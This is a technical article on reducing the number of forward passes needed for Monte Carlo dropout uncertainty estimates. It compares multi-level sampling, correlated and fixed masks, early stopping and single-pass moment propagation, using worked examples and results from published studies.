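A single pass is usually enough when a system needs only a label or a number, the training data are plentiful, and new inputs resemble the training data. Temperature scaling or conformal prediction can correct the network's confidence, and its predicted noise can identify difficult inputs. Kendall and Gal recommended modelling only the noise in the data for large datasets and for real-time use.

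They considered epistemic uncertainty important for small datasets and for safety-critical systems that may meet situations not seen in training. For example, when a medical scanner sends unusual images to a specialist, the harm from missing one can far outweigh the compute needed for a few dozen passes. The extra passes can also be worthwhile when choosing which expensive experiment or simulation to run next, since one crash simulation can take far longer than thousands of passes through a small network.

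For these tasks, a deep ensemble of about five networks is the stronger default if the developer has enough compute and storage for it. MC dropout makes more sense when training takes a lot of compute and predictions are few, when memory has room for only one set of weights, or when a suitable dropout network already exists. It also had better predictive quality in the crash and brain-signal studies, so a test on held-out data from the actual application is a better guide than the average ranking of the two methods.

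## Can fewer passes give the same estimate?

For a given network, input and dropout rate, no unbiased way of combining T independent passes has a smaller sampling error than their plain average. To get the same precision from fewer passes, a practitioner has to use masks that depend on one another, change the mask distribution, or stop early on easy inputs. Dependent masks work well in small examples, but the measured gains come from other kinds of sampling. Changing the distribution changes the average being estimated. Early stopping saves many passes when the user needs only a label, but far fewer when the user needs an error bar.

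### The limit for independent passes

A combined estimate is a weighted sum of the outputs, w₁ŷ₁ + … + w_Tŷ_T, with fixed weights. As before, μ and s² are the mean and variance of the output across masks. Every output has mean μ, so the estimate is unbiased (right on average) if the weights add up to 1. Its variance is s²(w₁² + … + w_T²).

Now write each weight as 1/T + e_t. The e_t add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel and the variance becomes

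s²/T + s²(e₁² + … + e_T²)

The second term is zero only when all the weights are equal, as in a plain average. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average of four passes has a variance of 0.30s², compared with 0.25s² for equal weights.

Switching to another unbiased formula doesn't reduce the number of passes needed. By a general theorem in statistics, the plain average has the lowest variance of all formulas that are unbiased for every possible distribution of the outputs. By the same theorem, the usual estimate V, with its divisor of T − 1, is the best unbiased estimate of the spread.

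A biased estimate can have a lower error for the same number of passes. Mixing the sampled average with the output of one weight-averaging pass reduces the sampling error but adds part of weight averaging's fixed error, b. In the two-unit network described earlier, five random passes and one weight-averaging pass, mixed in the best proportion, have an expected squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.022 for six random passes. But the best proportion depends on b, which practitioners don't know, so they would have to tune the proportion on validation data.

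### Multi-level Monte Carlo dropout

Pim and Pryer claim that their multi-level method reduces the sampling variance for the same number of passes. The idea comes from simulation, where a coarse model is biased but takes much less compute than an accurate, fine one. A multi-level estimate averages many coarse runs, then adds a correction from a few runs of both models with the same random numbers. Sharing the random numbers makes the two results similar, so a few runs are enough to measure the difference.

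In their version, the level is the number of passes in a group. With a ladder of 4, 8 and 16 passes, the estimate is the sum of three averages:

| Term | Repetitions | Variance of one repetition | New passes per repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 4 passes | M₀ | s²/4 | 4 |
| Mean of 8 passes minus the mean of the first 4 of them | M₁ | s²/8 | 4 |
| Mean of 16 passes minus the mean of the first 8 of them | M₂ | s²/16 | 8 |

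The total variance is s²/(4M₀) + s²/(8M₁) + s²/(16M₂), and the total number of passes is 4M₀ + 4M₁ + 8M₂. For a budget of 1,000 passes, their formula for the best allocation gives about 104, 73 and 37 repetitions. The lowest variance is the square of the sum of √(variance × passes) over the three rows, divided by the budget:

s² (1 + 0.707 + 0.707)² / 1,000 = 5.8 s²/1,000

Plain averaging over 1,000 passes gives a variance of s²/1,000. By the paper's formulas, the multi-level estimate therefore has about 5.8 times the variance of the plain average it is supposed to improve on. For the estimated spread, with Gaussian outputs, the ratio is 7.9.

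The figure of 5.8 mixes two assumptions. The variance formula treats the three terms as independent, while the count of passes assumes that they share passes. We can make the calculation consistent in either direction:

- **No sharing between terms.** The second term then needs 8 new passes per repetition and the third needs 16. The best variance is 9 times that of the plain average. The 83, 42 and 21 repetitions that Pim and Pryer print as optimal for the mean use up the 1,000 passes only in this case.
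- **Sharing, as in their algorithm.** The variance is 2.2 times that of the plain average. Working out the weights shows why it is still higher. In each group of 16 passes, the first four get a weight of −0.001 and the next four get a weight of zero, while the plain average gives every pass +0.001.

The method fails here because a mean of four dropout passes and a mean of sixteen are both unbiased, as Pim and Pryer note. The corrections therefore have an expected value of zero and add only noise.

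Their experiments do not contradict this. They trained small networks to solve two differential-equation problems and compared ways of dividing a fixed budget of 1,000 passes among the three terms. Every division had to include at least two repetitions of each term, which ruled out the plain average. The experiments therefore show which multi-level allocation is best, but not whether it beats ordinary MC dropout.

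Multi-level sampling could help if some passes took less compute than others. For example, a low-precision copy of the network might need a tenth of the arithmetic and, with the same mask, differ from the full network by an amount whose variance is 5 per cent of s². Averaging many low-precision passes and correcting the result with a few pairs of low- and full-precision passes, each pair sharing a mask, would then give about 30 per cent of the plain average's variance for the same compute. Pim and Pryer mention networks of different resolution as another possible hierarchy but don't develop the idea.

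### Masks that balance one another

If the outputs of any two passes have correlation r, the variance of their sum gains a covariance r s² for each of the T(T − 1) ordered pairs. The variance of the average is then

s² (1 + (T − 1) r) / T

Negative correlation helps because a high output tends to come with a low one, so their errors partly cancel. Ten passes are about as precise as 18 independent ones when r = −0.05, but only about as precise as seven when r = +0.05.

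**Antithetic masks** are generated in pairs from the same random numbers. For each unit, the first mask drops the unit if a random number u between 0 and 1 is below the dropout rate d, and the second drops it if 1 − u is below d. Each is an ordinary dropout mask, so the average stays unbiased. *Hierarchical Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2019) gives the variance of the average of such a pair as s²(1 + r)/2, which is the formula above with T = 2.

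The dropout rate d limits how negative r can be. When d is below one half, no unit is dropped from both masks, but some units are kept in both, so the masks are not exact opposites. The correlation between a unit's two mask entries is −d/(1 − d). The output correlation r can't be lower than this in any network, because interactions between units can only raise it.

| Dropout rate | Lowest possible correlation | Largest cut in variance |
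|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | 5% |
| 10% | −0.11 | 11% |
| 20% | −0.25 | 25% |
| 50% | −1 | 100% |

At the dropout rates of 10 to 20 per cent common in current networks, antithetic pairs therefore give at most the precision of a third more independent passes. At 50 per cent, they can also do worse than independent passes. If the output depends only on whether two units are in the same state, both masks in a pair give the same output, so the second pass adds no information.

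**Stratified masks** spread the dropped units evenly over more than two passes. With a dropout rate of 20 per cent and five passes, the method drops each unit in exactly one pass, chosen at random and separately for each unit. Each pass, taken alone, still uses an ordinary dropout mask.

In the two-unit network, the output is 1 only when the second unit is dropped and the first is kept. With five stratified passes, the second unit is dropped in exactly one pass, and the first unit is kept in that pass with probability 0.8. The average of the five outputs is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the correct 0.16, and its variance is 0.0064, compared with 0.0269 for independent masks. Five stratified passes are as precise as 21 independent ones, and the chance that all five outputs are 0 falls from 42 to 20 per cent.

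The gain from stratified masks depends on where the variance comes from. They remove the part due to single units, which is 81 per cent of the total in this example, but slightly increase the part due to interactions between units. These interactions may be much larger in a deep network with dropout in every layer. If the output were linear in the masks, five stratified passes would give the exact mean, but so would a single pass with weight averaging.

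**Quasi-random masks** extend the idea to combinations of units by using sequences of points that fill a space more evenly than random ones. But in a network with 5,000 droppable units, each mask needs a point in 5,000 dimensions, and fifty points can't cover such a space evenly.

The measured gains come from other problems:

- *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports confidence intervals up to 90 per cent narrower, and about 100 times less computation, when an image generator starts from pairs of opposite noise. By the pair formula, this corresponds to r = −0.99. Gaussian noise has an exact opposite, which a dropout mask at a rate of 10 per cent does not.
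- *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) builds pairs of masks from u and 1 − u, exactly as above. Its masks hide words from a language model during training, and the method reduces the noise in the training loss.
- *Computational Investigation of Low-Discrepancy Sequences in Simulation Algorithms for Bayesian Networks* (2013) found significant improvements from quasi-random sequences. Bayesian networks are graphs of linked random variables, quite different from Bayesian neural networks, and usually have far fewer dimensions.
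- *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) lists Latin hypercube sampling, a general form of stratification, among techniques that reduce the number of samples, without a measurement for dropout.

Stratified masks are easy to try because they change only the code that draws the masks, but a pilot run on the actual network is needed to tell whether they help.

Negatively correlated passes also require a different way of measuring the spread. The usual estimate V averages s²(1 − r), so negative correlation makes it too high, by 19 per cent in the two-unit example. With ten independent blocks of five stratified passes, the excess falls to less than 2 per cent, and the spread of the ten block averages gives a valid standard error.

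Positive correlation is useful for comparing inputs. If two inputs share the same T masks and their outputs have correlation r across masks, the difference between the two averages has variance 2s²(1 − r)/T, instead of 2s²/T with separate masks. For similar inputs with r = 0.9, five shared masks give as precise a comparison as fifty separate ones. This could save many passes in a search for the best design, where only differences between candidates matter.

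### More varied masks

Many units in a trained network behave almost identically, and dropping one of two such units hardly changes the output if the other remains. The outputs of ordinary dropout therefore often vary less than they could. Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov (2020), in *Dropout Strikes Back*, instead choose masks that keep units with different behaviour. They measure the correlation between every pair of units in a layer on a sample of data. A determinantal point process then randomly selects a set of units to keep, with a probability proportional to the determinant of the set's correlation matrix. For two units with correlation c, the determinant is 1 − c². This is 0.99 for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.10 for a correlation of 0.95, so a mask that keeps only the two similar units is about a tenth as likely as one that keeps only the two dissimilar units.

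The network and its training stay the same. The method divides each kept unit's output by that unit's probability of being kept, to preserve each layer's average signal. Drawing a mask for a layer of 1,024 units takes on the order of a billion operations, but the masks can be drawn once and reused for every input.

On one regression dataset, ordinary MC dropout needed more than 100 passes before its log-likelihood levelled off. Tsymbalov and colleagues then compared the methods at 10, 30 and 100 passes on six datasets, using networks with three hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.5. One of their two determinantal methods always had the best log-likelihood, and the basic one did well with only 10 passes. On ImageNet, with dropout only before the last layer, the basic method used 2 per cent more compute than MC dropout and was clearly better at identifying reliable predictions.

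The results on unfamiliar data are less certain. The researchers trained on half of the range of one feature in a concrete-strength dataset and tested on the other half. They then measured the share of test points with an uncertainty above the 80th percentile for the training data. This share was 55 per cent for MC dropout and 70 per cent for the determinantal method, but the standard deviations were almost 28 and 26 percentage points, and the researchers advise caution.

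These masks are still independent of one another, so the variance of the average is still s²/T. But the units within a mask are no longer independent, and both s² and the mean across masks differ from those of ordinary dropout. The ten passes that did well therefore estimate a different quantity from 1,000 ordinary passes, one that matched the data better in these tests.

### A few fixed masks

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) uses a small, fixed set of masks, typically four. During training, each example passes through the network with one of the four masks, chosen at random. For a prediction, the network runs once with each mask. Since the four masks are the whole distribution, four passes give its average without sampling error.

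Three numbers control the masks: how many there are (N), how many units each keeps (M), and a scale S. The procedure is:

1. Create N lists of M × S zeros.
2. In each list, set M randomly chosen entries to 1.
3. Delete the positions that are zero in every list, since no mask uses those units.

The scale determines how much the masks overlap. Two masks share M/S units on average and together use 2M − M/S, so the shared fraction is about

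(M/S) / (2M − M/S) = 1 / (2S − 1)

With S = 1 all the masks are identical and the method reduces to a single network. With S = 2 the masks share a third of their units. With a very large S they share none, and the result resembles a deep ensemble. Increasing N instead, so that training rarely repeats a mask, makes the method approach MC dropout with a dropout rate of 1 − 1/S.

Durasov and colleagues blame MC dropout's weakness on this overlap. At a dropout rate of 10 per cent, the best in their tests, two random masks share 82 per cent of the units that either one keeps. During training, each unit also has to work with every possible combination of other units, which makes predictions from different masks more alike.

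The comparison used CIFAR-10, with four passes per method, and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The detection score is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | One network | MC dropout | Masksembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Calibration error | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
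| Detection score | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Number of weights, relative to one network | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Training time (minutes) | 10 | 12 | 16 | 40 |

Masksembles matched the ensemble, but its network was 2.3 times as large as the MC dropout network, so some of its advantage over MC dropout may come from size. The limit of four passes also favours Masksembles, because four random dropout masks still leave a sampling error.

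The ImageNet comparison used networks of equal size, apart from the ensemble. Accuracy was 69 per cent for MC dropout, 70 to 72 per cent for Masksembles, depending on how much the masks overlapped, and 74 per cent for the ensemble. Less overlap reduced calibration error from 0.03 to 0.02 but lowered accuracy, because each mask left a smaller network. Durasov and colleagues call the results very close to the ensemble's, which is true of calibration, but Masksembles' accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower. Masksembles took 55 to 70 hours to train, compared with 80 for MC dropout and 200 for the ensemble.

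Fixed masks could also reduce the arithmetic in each pass. A mask that keeps half the units in every layer leaves a network with about a quarter of the multiplications, so four such passes need about as much arithmetic as one full pass. Ordinary software doesn't get this saving because it still multiplies by the zeros. Durasov and colleagues left this improvement for future work.

*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) applies the method to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, and describes Masksembles as needing a single forward pass. That pass processes a batch of copies with different masks, so it still takes four times the arithmetic after the first mask. *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications* (2021) pursues the same goal on phones by making the sampled subnetworks more varied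 and branching the network.

The drawback of a fixed set of masks is that if four predictions turn out to be too few to rank the uncertain inputs, the model has to be trained again with more masks.

### One random choice per layer

*Scale-Dropout* (Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues, 2023) reduced the randomness much further. It uses binary neural networks, in which every weight is −1 or +1. These coarse weights reduce accuracy, so each layer compensates by multiplying its outputs by a learned list of scaling factors. Scale-Dropout makes one random choice per layer, either applying the whole list or replacing every factor with 1. A network with 18 such layers has 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible masks, whereas ordinary dropout has 2⁵⁰ for a single layer of 50 units.

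They report that their method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off after 20 to 50 passes. In the same kind of network, accuracy levelled off after 200 passes with MC dropout and after 100 with a variant that drops individual weights. An earlier study they cite put the MC dropout and variant figures at 100 and 90. They calculate that their method needs up to 180 fewer passes and a tenth of the energy per prediction.

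The networks being compared have different output distributions. If a curve levels off once the sampling error s²/T is small enough, then levelling off after a tenth as many passes suggests that s² is about ten times smaller, so predictions vary less from mask to mask. This makes the average converge faster, but it can also weaken the signal of epistemic uncertainty.

Accuracy that levels off after fewer passes isn't necessarily higher. On the VGG classifier, Scale-Dropout reached 90.45 per cent accuracy, while MC dropout with 32-bit weights reached 91.64 per cent with ReLU units and 89.49 per cent with a tanh-like function. On ResNet-20, a smaller network, sampling raised Scale-Dropout's accuracy from 84.63 to 86.05 per cent, compared with 86.94 per cent for MC dropout. On a chip with one-bit memory, the energy saved may be worth losing a point of accuracy. But these results are not evidence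 that an existing MC dropout network could use 20 passes instead of 200.

These results are from 2020 to 2023, and later work still treats repeated passes as the main computational burden. Klein wrote in 2025 that, for uncertainty estimates of comparable quality, MC dropout often needs more passes than methods that use more computation during training.

### Stopping early on easy inputs

A stopping rule chooses T separately for each input, so that easy inputs don't use the passes that only difficult ones need. For a classifier, a simple version is:

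1. Run five passes.
2. Find the two classes with the highest average probabilities, and the gap g between them.
3. Calculate the standard deviation σ of that gap from pass to pass. The standard error of the average gap is σ/√T.
4. Stop if g is more than two standard errors. Otherwise run five more passes and check again, up to a maximum such as 200.

Suppose the gap is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After five passes the standard error is 0.09, so the gap is almost seven standard errors wide and the label is settled. If the gap is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the rule needs 144 passes, like the borderline case calculated earlier.

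If 90 per cent of inputs stop after five passes and the rest use all 200, the average is 24.5 passes, about an eighth of the fixed 200. The slowest inputs still take 200 passes, so the rule reduces total compute more than the worst-case delay. On a GPU, the system also has to replace finished inputs in the batch with new ones, or their places stay empty until the last input finishes.

The saving is smaller when the user wants accurate average probabilities. For a fixed total number of passes, the average sampling variance over all inputs is lowest when each input's share is proportional to its standard deviation s. Suppose nine inputs in ten have s = 0.05 and the tenth has s = 0.3. With an average of 50 passes per input, the best split is 33 for each of the nine and 200 for the tenth. This halves the average sampling variance, as would doubling the total number of passes with an equal split.

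Easy inputs save hardly any passes when the goal is an error bar. With Gaussian outputs, the variance estimated from five passes has a relative error of 71 per cent, however easy the input. A rule that stops sampling as soon as the label is clear therefore gives a very rough error bar.

A user who only needs to know whether the uncertainty exceeds an alarm threshold can still stop sampling early if the estimate is far from the threshold. For Gaussian outputs, ten passes are enough to decide with 95 per cent confidence if the estimated variance is below 0.3 times or above 2.1 times the threshold. With 50 passes, the limits are 0.64 and 1.4 times the threshold.

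The rule has to use the standard error, σ/√T, which shrinks with more passes, while an error bar describes the spread, σ, which does not. Ahmed and colleagues give a formula for each kind of interval and treat the second as an approximation of the first, but with 50 passes they differ by a factor of about seven. If the standard-error interval were reported as the model's uncertainty, running more passes could make it arbitrarily narrow.

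### The bias from stopping on a noisy estimate

A stopping rule uses the same random outputs to decide when to stop and to calculate the answer, which causes three problems.

**Repeated checks raise the error rate.** Suppose two classes are exactly tied and the outputs are Gaussian with a known spread. A single check at 1.96 standard errors gives a false winner 5 per cent of the time. The error rate rises to 14 per cent with five equally spaced checks and 25 per cent with twenty. A stricter threshold corrects this but takes more passes.

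The first estimate of the spread is poor. With only five passes, a single check needs a margin of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96 for the same reliability, because the standard error itself is uncertain. In the worst case, all five outputs agree by chance, as they do 42 per cent of the time in the two-unit network, so the estimated spread is zero and the rule stops.

**Stopping when the passes agree biases the average.** Suppose we run five passes of the two-unit network, stop if they all agree, and otherwise continue to 50. When we stop early, the estimate is almost always 0. When we continue, the average includes the first five passes, at least one of which was a 1. Over many repetitions the estimates average 0.10, although the true mean is 0.16 and each pass is unbiased. The rule uses 31 passes on average, which reduces compute by 38 per cent but also lowers the average estimate by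 38 per cent.

The last problem can be corrected by using the first five passes only to decide how many more to run, and computing the estimate from the new passes alone. The estimate's average is then 0.16 again, because the number of new passes no longer depends on their own outputs. This adds five passes per input, which can double the compute for an easy input. A higher minimum number of passes makes false certainty rarer. With 20 passes, all outputs of the two-unit network are 0 in only 3 per cent of cases.

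*ARB-Dropout* (2025) also adapts to each input, but uses a single pass. It sets the dropout rate from the variance of the gradients for that input and calculates the resulting spread with a formula, so it doesn't need to decide when to stop sampling.

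## Can a single pass replace the sampling?

A single pass can often reproduce the average of many dropout passes and their ranking of inputs by uncertainty, but it often gets the size of the uncertainty wrong. Moment propagation calculates how the mean and variance of each activation change from layer to layer, and usually takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass. Distillation trains a second network to predict the result of the sampling, which is as fast to run as an ordinary network but may be too confident on unfamiliar inputs. Other methods don't use the dropout distribution and instead measure how far an input is from the training data.

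### Following the mean and variance through the layers

All the randomness in MC dropout comes from the masks, so every activation before the first dropout layer has zero variance. From that layer on, moment propagation needs a rule for each kind of layer.

**Dropout.** Suppose an activation reaches a dropout layer with mean m and variance v, and the keep probability is p. Multiplying it by an independent mask entry gives

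mean = pm

variance = pv + p(1 − p)m²

The term p(1 − p)m² is the variance that the mask adds, and pv is what remains of the variance from earlier dropout layers.

**Linear layers.** Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which has their variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. A layer with weight matrix M turns it into

M S Mᵀ

where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped. The means pass through the layer as ordinary activations would. Both rules are exact for any distribution, and they also cover convolutions, which are linear.

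**Non-linear functions.** No exact rule uses only the mean and variance here, because the result depends on the whole distribution of the input. There are two common approximations. First-order expansion replaces the function g with a straight line that has the same value and slope at the mean:

mean = g(m), variance = g′(m)² v

For a ReLU, this leaves both numbers unchanged if m is positive and sets both to zero if m is negative.

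The other approximation treats the input as Gaussian. With a = m/√v, φ(a) for the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) for the area under it to the left of a, the output of a ReLU has

mean = m Φ(a) + √v φ(a)

variance = (m² + v) Φ(a) + m√v φ(a) − mean²

*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) traces these formulas to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999. The Gaussian assumption is reasonable when many units each contribute a little to the sum, but poor when a few units dominate it.

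### The two-unit network without sampling

In the two-unit network, the activations are 1 and 2, the keep probability is 0.8 and the outgoing weights are +1 and −1. After dropout, the activations have means of 0.8 and 1.6 and variances of 0.16 and 0.64. Their weighted sum has a mean of −0.8 and a variance of 0.8. Both values are exact, and the approximation begins at the ReLU. The table also shows the case where the weights swap signs, so that the mean of the sum is +0.8.

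| | Exact | Gaussian rule | First-order expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights: mean | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Original weights: standard deviation | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Signs swapped: mean | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Signs swapped: standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

First-order expansion gives no uncertainty in the first case and about 50 per cent too much in the second, because it leaves out the effect of the masks that push the sum across zero. The Gaussian rule is closer, but its standard deviation is still 29 per cent too low in the first case and 26 per cent too high in the second. Two units are the worst case for the Gaussian rule. If the same mean and variance came from hundreds of small contributions, the sum would be nearly Gaussian and the rule nearly exact.

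### Why the covariance matrix is too large

A layer with N activations has a covariance matrix with N² entries. A segmentation network that keeps 64 channels for an image of 360 by 480 pixels has about 11 million activations in one layer, so the matrix would have about 120 trillion entries and take up roughly 500 terabytes. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ordinary pass takes a million multiplications, while computing the covariance M S Mᵀ takes two billion.

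Most methods for large networks therefore keep only the diagonal of S. The rule for a linear layer then becomes

variance of output i = Σ_j M_ij² v_j

which is an ordinary pass with squared weights and variances in place of activations. Together with the mean, this takes about twice the arithmetic of one pass.

The diagonal rule leaves out the covariance between units that depend on the same dropped unit. Suppose a unit with activation 1 and a dropout rate of 0.2 feeds two units in the next layer, each through a weight of 1. Both then have a variance of 0.16, and they always rise and fall together. The rule gives a variance of 0.32 whether the following layer adds them or subtracts one from the other, but the true variance is 0.64 for the sum and 0 for the difference. With 100 such units added together, the rule gives only a hundredth of the true variance.

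A single pass can keep the covariances in small networks, even across a ReLU. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* gives the covariance of two outputs as a series. For a ReLU, the first term is the covariance of the two inputs multiplied by each unit's probability of being active. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the exact mean and variance for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a Gaussian input. The result does not extend directly to deeper networks, because the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian.

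### Propagating the variance alone

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) applies these rules to networks trained with dropout. It takes the mean prediction from weight averaging and calculates only the variance, mainly with first-order expansion.

Postels and colleagues propagated the full covariance matrix through one hidden layer on nine of the regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani used, and compared the result with 10,000 dropout passes. On Boston Housing, propagation cut the running time from 3.47 to 0.06 seconds. The error rose from 3.06 to 3.13 and the log-likelihood fell from −2.55 to −2.65, but both differences were smaller than the standard errors of the propagated results. The log-likelihood fell most on a naval propulsion dataset, from 4.36 to 3.64. The network fits that dataset almost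 perfectly, and Postels and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption may fail there.

The method's shorter running time depends on comparing it with 10,000 sampling passes. Postels and colleagues report that it is faster than sampling only above about 175 passes, because the covariance matrix takes so much arithmetic. On this small network, 50 sampling passes would have taken less time than their single pass.

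They also measured how close each method came to the result of 10,000 passes on Boston Housing, which they treated as the truth. The standard deviation from their formula was closer than the one from 500 passes. For Gaussian outputs, 500 passes give a relative error of about 3 per cent, so the formula was accurate here. Sampling gave a better mean from about 100 passes onwards. Since sampling beats weight averaging once T exceeds s²/b², the fixed error of weight averaging was about a tenth of the spread across masks.

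For images, Postels and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. They tested this on the CamVid street scenes with two versions of Bayesian SegNet, one with dropout in the central encoder and decoder units and one with a single dropout layer before the classifier. In the first version, the average difference between the calculated and the sampled variance was 93.7 per cent of the average sampled variance. If the calculated values were too low everywhere, the method captured about 6 per cent of the sampled variance, and its error bars were about a quarter as wide as those from sampling. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the last dropout layer and the output, since the missing covariances matter more with each layer.

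The formula preserved the ranking of pixels by uncertainty much better than the variances themselves. With pixels sorted by uncertainty, the curves showing the share of wrong labels were similar for the formula and for 50 passes. A system that sends its most uncertain 10 per cent of pixels for review could therefore use the formula, but one that compares the variance with a threshold chosen by sampling could not. The formula's running time was constant, while that of sampling rose in proportion to the number of passes, T, even when the outputs of the layers before the first dropout layer were cached.

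With dropout only before the classifier, the formula also gave higher uncertainty for unfamiliar objects. When Postels and colleagues trained the network without pedestrians and cyclists, the average uncertainty of those two classes rose more than that of any other class.

Where the only dropout layer comes just before a final linear layer, the formula is exact. The variance of the output is then

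p(1 − p) Σ_k w_k² a_k²

where a_k are the last hidden activations and w_k their outgoing weights. For regression networks of this kind, sampling is unnecessary, since the mean from weight averaging is exact too. But the formula saves the least here, where sampling takes little extra compute anyway. It would save the most when dropout comes early in the network, which is also where the approximation is least accurate.

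### Propagating the mean as well

*Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* applies the Gaussian rule to the mean as well as the variance, to reduce the error that weight averaging makes in the mean. It uses only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. For regression, the result is a single Gaussian whose variance is the propagated variance plus the noise variance 1/τ.

The table compares log-likelihoods from this method and that of Postels and colleagues with those from 10,000 passes. Each group trained its own networks, so the two sampling columns differ slightly.

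| Dataset | Postels and colleagues: 10,000 passes | Postels and colleagues: variance only | Single shot: 10,000 passes | Single shot: mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.55 | −2.65 | −2.57 | −2.56 |
| Concrete Strength | −3.11 | −3.13 | −3.12 | −3.13 |
| Energy Efficiency | −1.91 | −1.96 | −1.95 | −2.01 |
| Naval Propulsion | 4.36 | 3.64 | 4.36 | 3.60 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | −2.32 | −2.10 | −2.35 | −2.11 |

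Propagating the mean made little difference to the log-likelihood in these one-layer networks. Both methods did worse on the naval data and better on the yacht data. The single-shot method's root-mean-square error was no higher than sampling's on any of the nine datasets, although the differences were well within the standard errors.

*Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* replaced 10,000 sampling passes with a single propagation, which cut the measured time from 2.51 to 0.04 seconds on Boston Housing, a factor of 63, and from 31.38 to 0.05 seconds on the much larger Protein Structure dataset, a factor of 628. Both speedups are far below the paper's own estimate, which is roughly the number of passes replaced. The propagation took almost the same time on every dataset, so much of that time was probably overhead unrelated to the arithmetic.

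*Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks* (Brach, Sick and Dürr, 2023) extended the method to image classifiers, which need two more rules, one for max-pooling and one for softmax. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest activation in each small region of the image. The mean and variance of the larger of two independent Gaussian numbers have exact formulas, so the method combines the activations in a region one at a time, treating each intermediate result as Gaussian. For two activations with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean of the larger is 0.56, whereas a pass that uses only the means gives 0. For the final softmax, the method uses an approximate formula for the average class probabilities.

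They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a small network that has three convolutional layers and a dropout rate of 0.3:

| | One pass, weight averaging | 50 dropout passes | Moment propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 71.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Moment propagation had almost all of the benefit of sampling. In a second test, Brach and colleagues trained the network on five of the ten classes and used the entropy of its predictions to detect images from the other five. On these unfamiliar images, the entropy from moment propagation had a correlation of 0.97 with the entropy from 50 dropout passes, compared with 0.89 for weight averaging. About 20 dropout passes detected unfamiliar images as well as moment propagation did, and 30 did slightly better.

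These results are for a small network that is far less accurate than current classifiers on the same images. It has few layers over which errors from ignoring covariances can build up.

### Transformers and deeper networks

More recent work applies moment propagation to large networks, but with Gaussian distributions over the weights instead of dropout masks. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, used first-order expansion in a vision transformer and in the language model GPT-2. Attention layers in transformers multiply activations by one another, so the linear rule does not apply. Li and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed and propagate uncertainty only through the values they combine. They placed distributions over the weights of only some layers, in the last two blocks of the vision transformer and the last four blocks of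 GPT-2.

For the image model with a variational posterior, the method reduced the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 from 0.568 with 50 samples to 0.451, with accuracy unchanged at 88.5 per cent. Part of this gain may come from a scaling factor for the predicted variance, which Li and colleagues fitted on validation data for their own method. On GPT-2, the log-likelihood was better than with sampling on one of three tasks and worse on the other two, although they describe their method as systematically better. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 66.5 per cent with sampling to 41.6 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

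In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out a structural weakness of first-order expansion. Until the final softmax, the propagated means are identical to the activations of a single network with average weights. Rescaling all the variances by one number then improves calibration but hardly changes which inputs look uncertain.

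Their own method, calibrated variance propagation, lets the variance change the mean at every non-linear step. They use exact formulas for Gaussian inputs to the activation functions, and a new rule for normalisation layers, which subtract the average of a list of D activations and divide by its standard deviation. Randomness in the activations makes the list more spread out on average, so the divisor should be larger. The expected squared divisor is

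s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D) v̄

where s²(μ) is the variance of the list of means and v̄ is the average variance of the activations. They then multiply the variance by a fitted scaling factor at several points in the network, to correct the errors that come from ignoring covariances.

The table compares the method with sampling on three networks, two that classify images and one (ViLT) that answers questions about images. Coverage is the largest share of inputs that a model can answer with at most 1 per cent of its answers wrong, starting with its most confident answers. Times are relative to the time one sample takes.

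| | Time | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: coverage | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: coverage | Questions: accuracy | Questions: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with mean weights | about 1 | 77.2 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 52.8 | 69.2 | 13.3 |
| 2 samples | 2 | 76.4 | 22.2 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 68.0 | 13.2 |
| 4 samples | 4 | 76.9 | 23.0 | 87.5 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 15.7 |
| First-order expansion | 2.0 to 2.6 | 77.2 | 23.3 | 87.2 | 51.3 | 69.2 | 13.3 |
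| Calibrated variance propagation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 77.5 | 23.8 | 88.1 | 56.9 | 69.3 | 17.4 |

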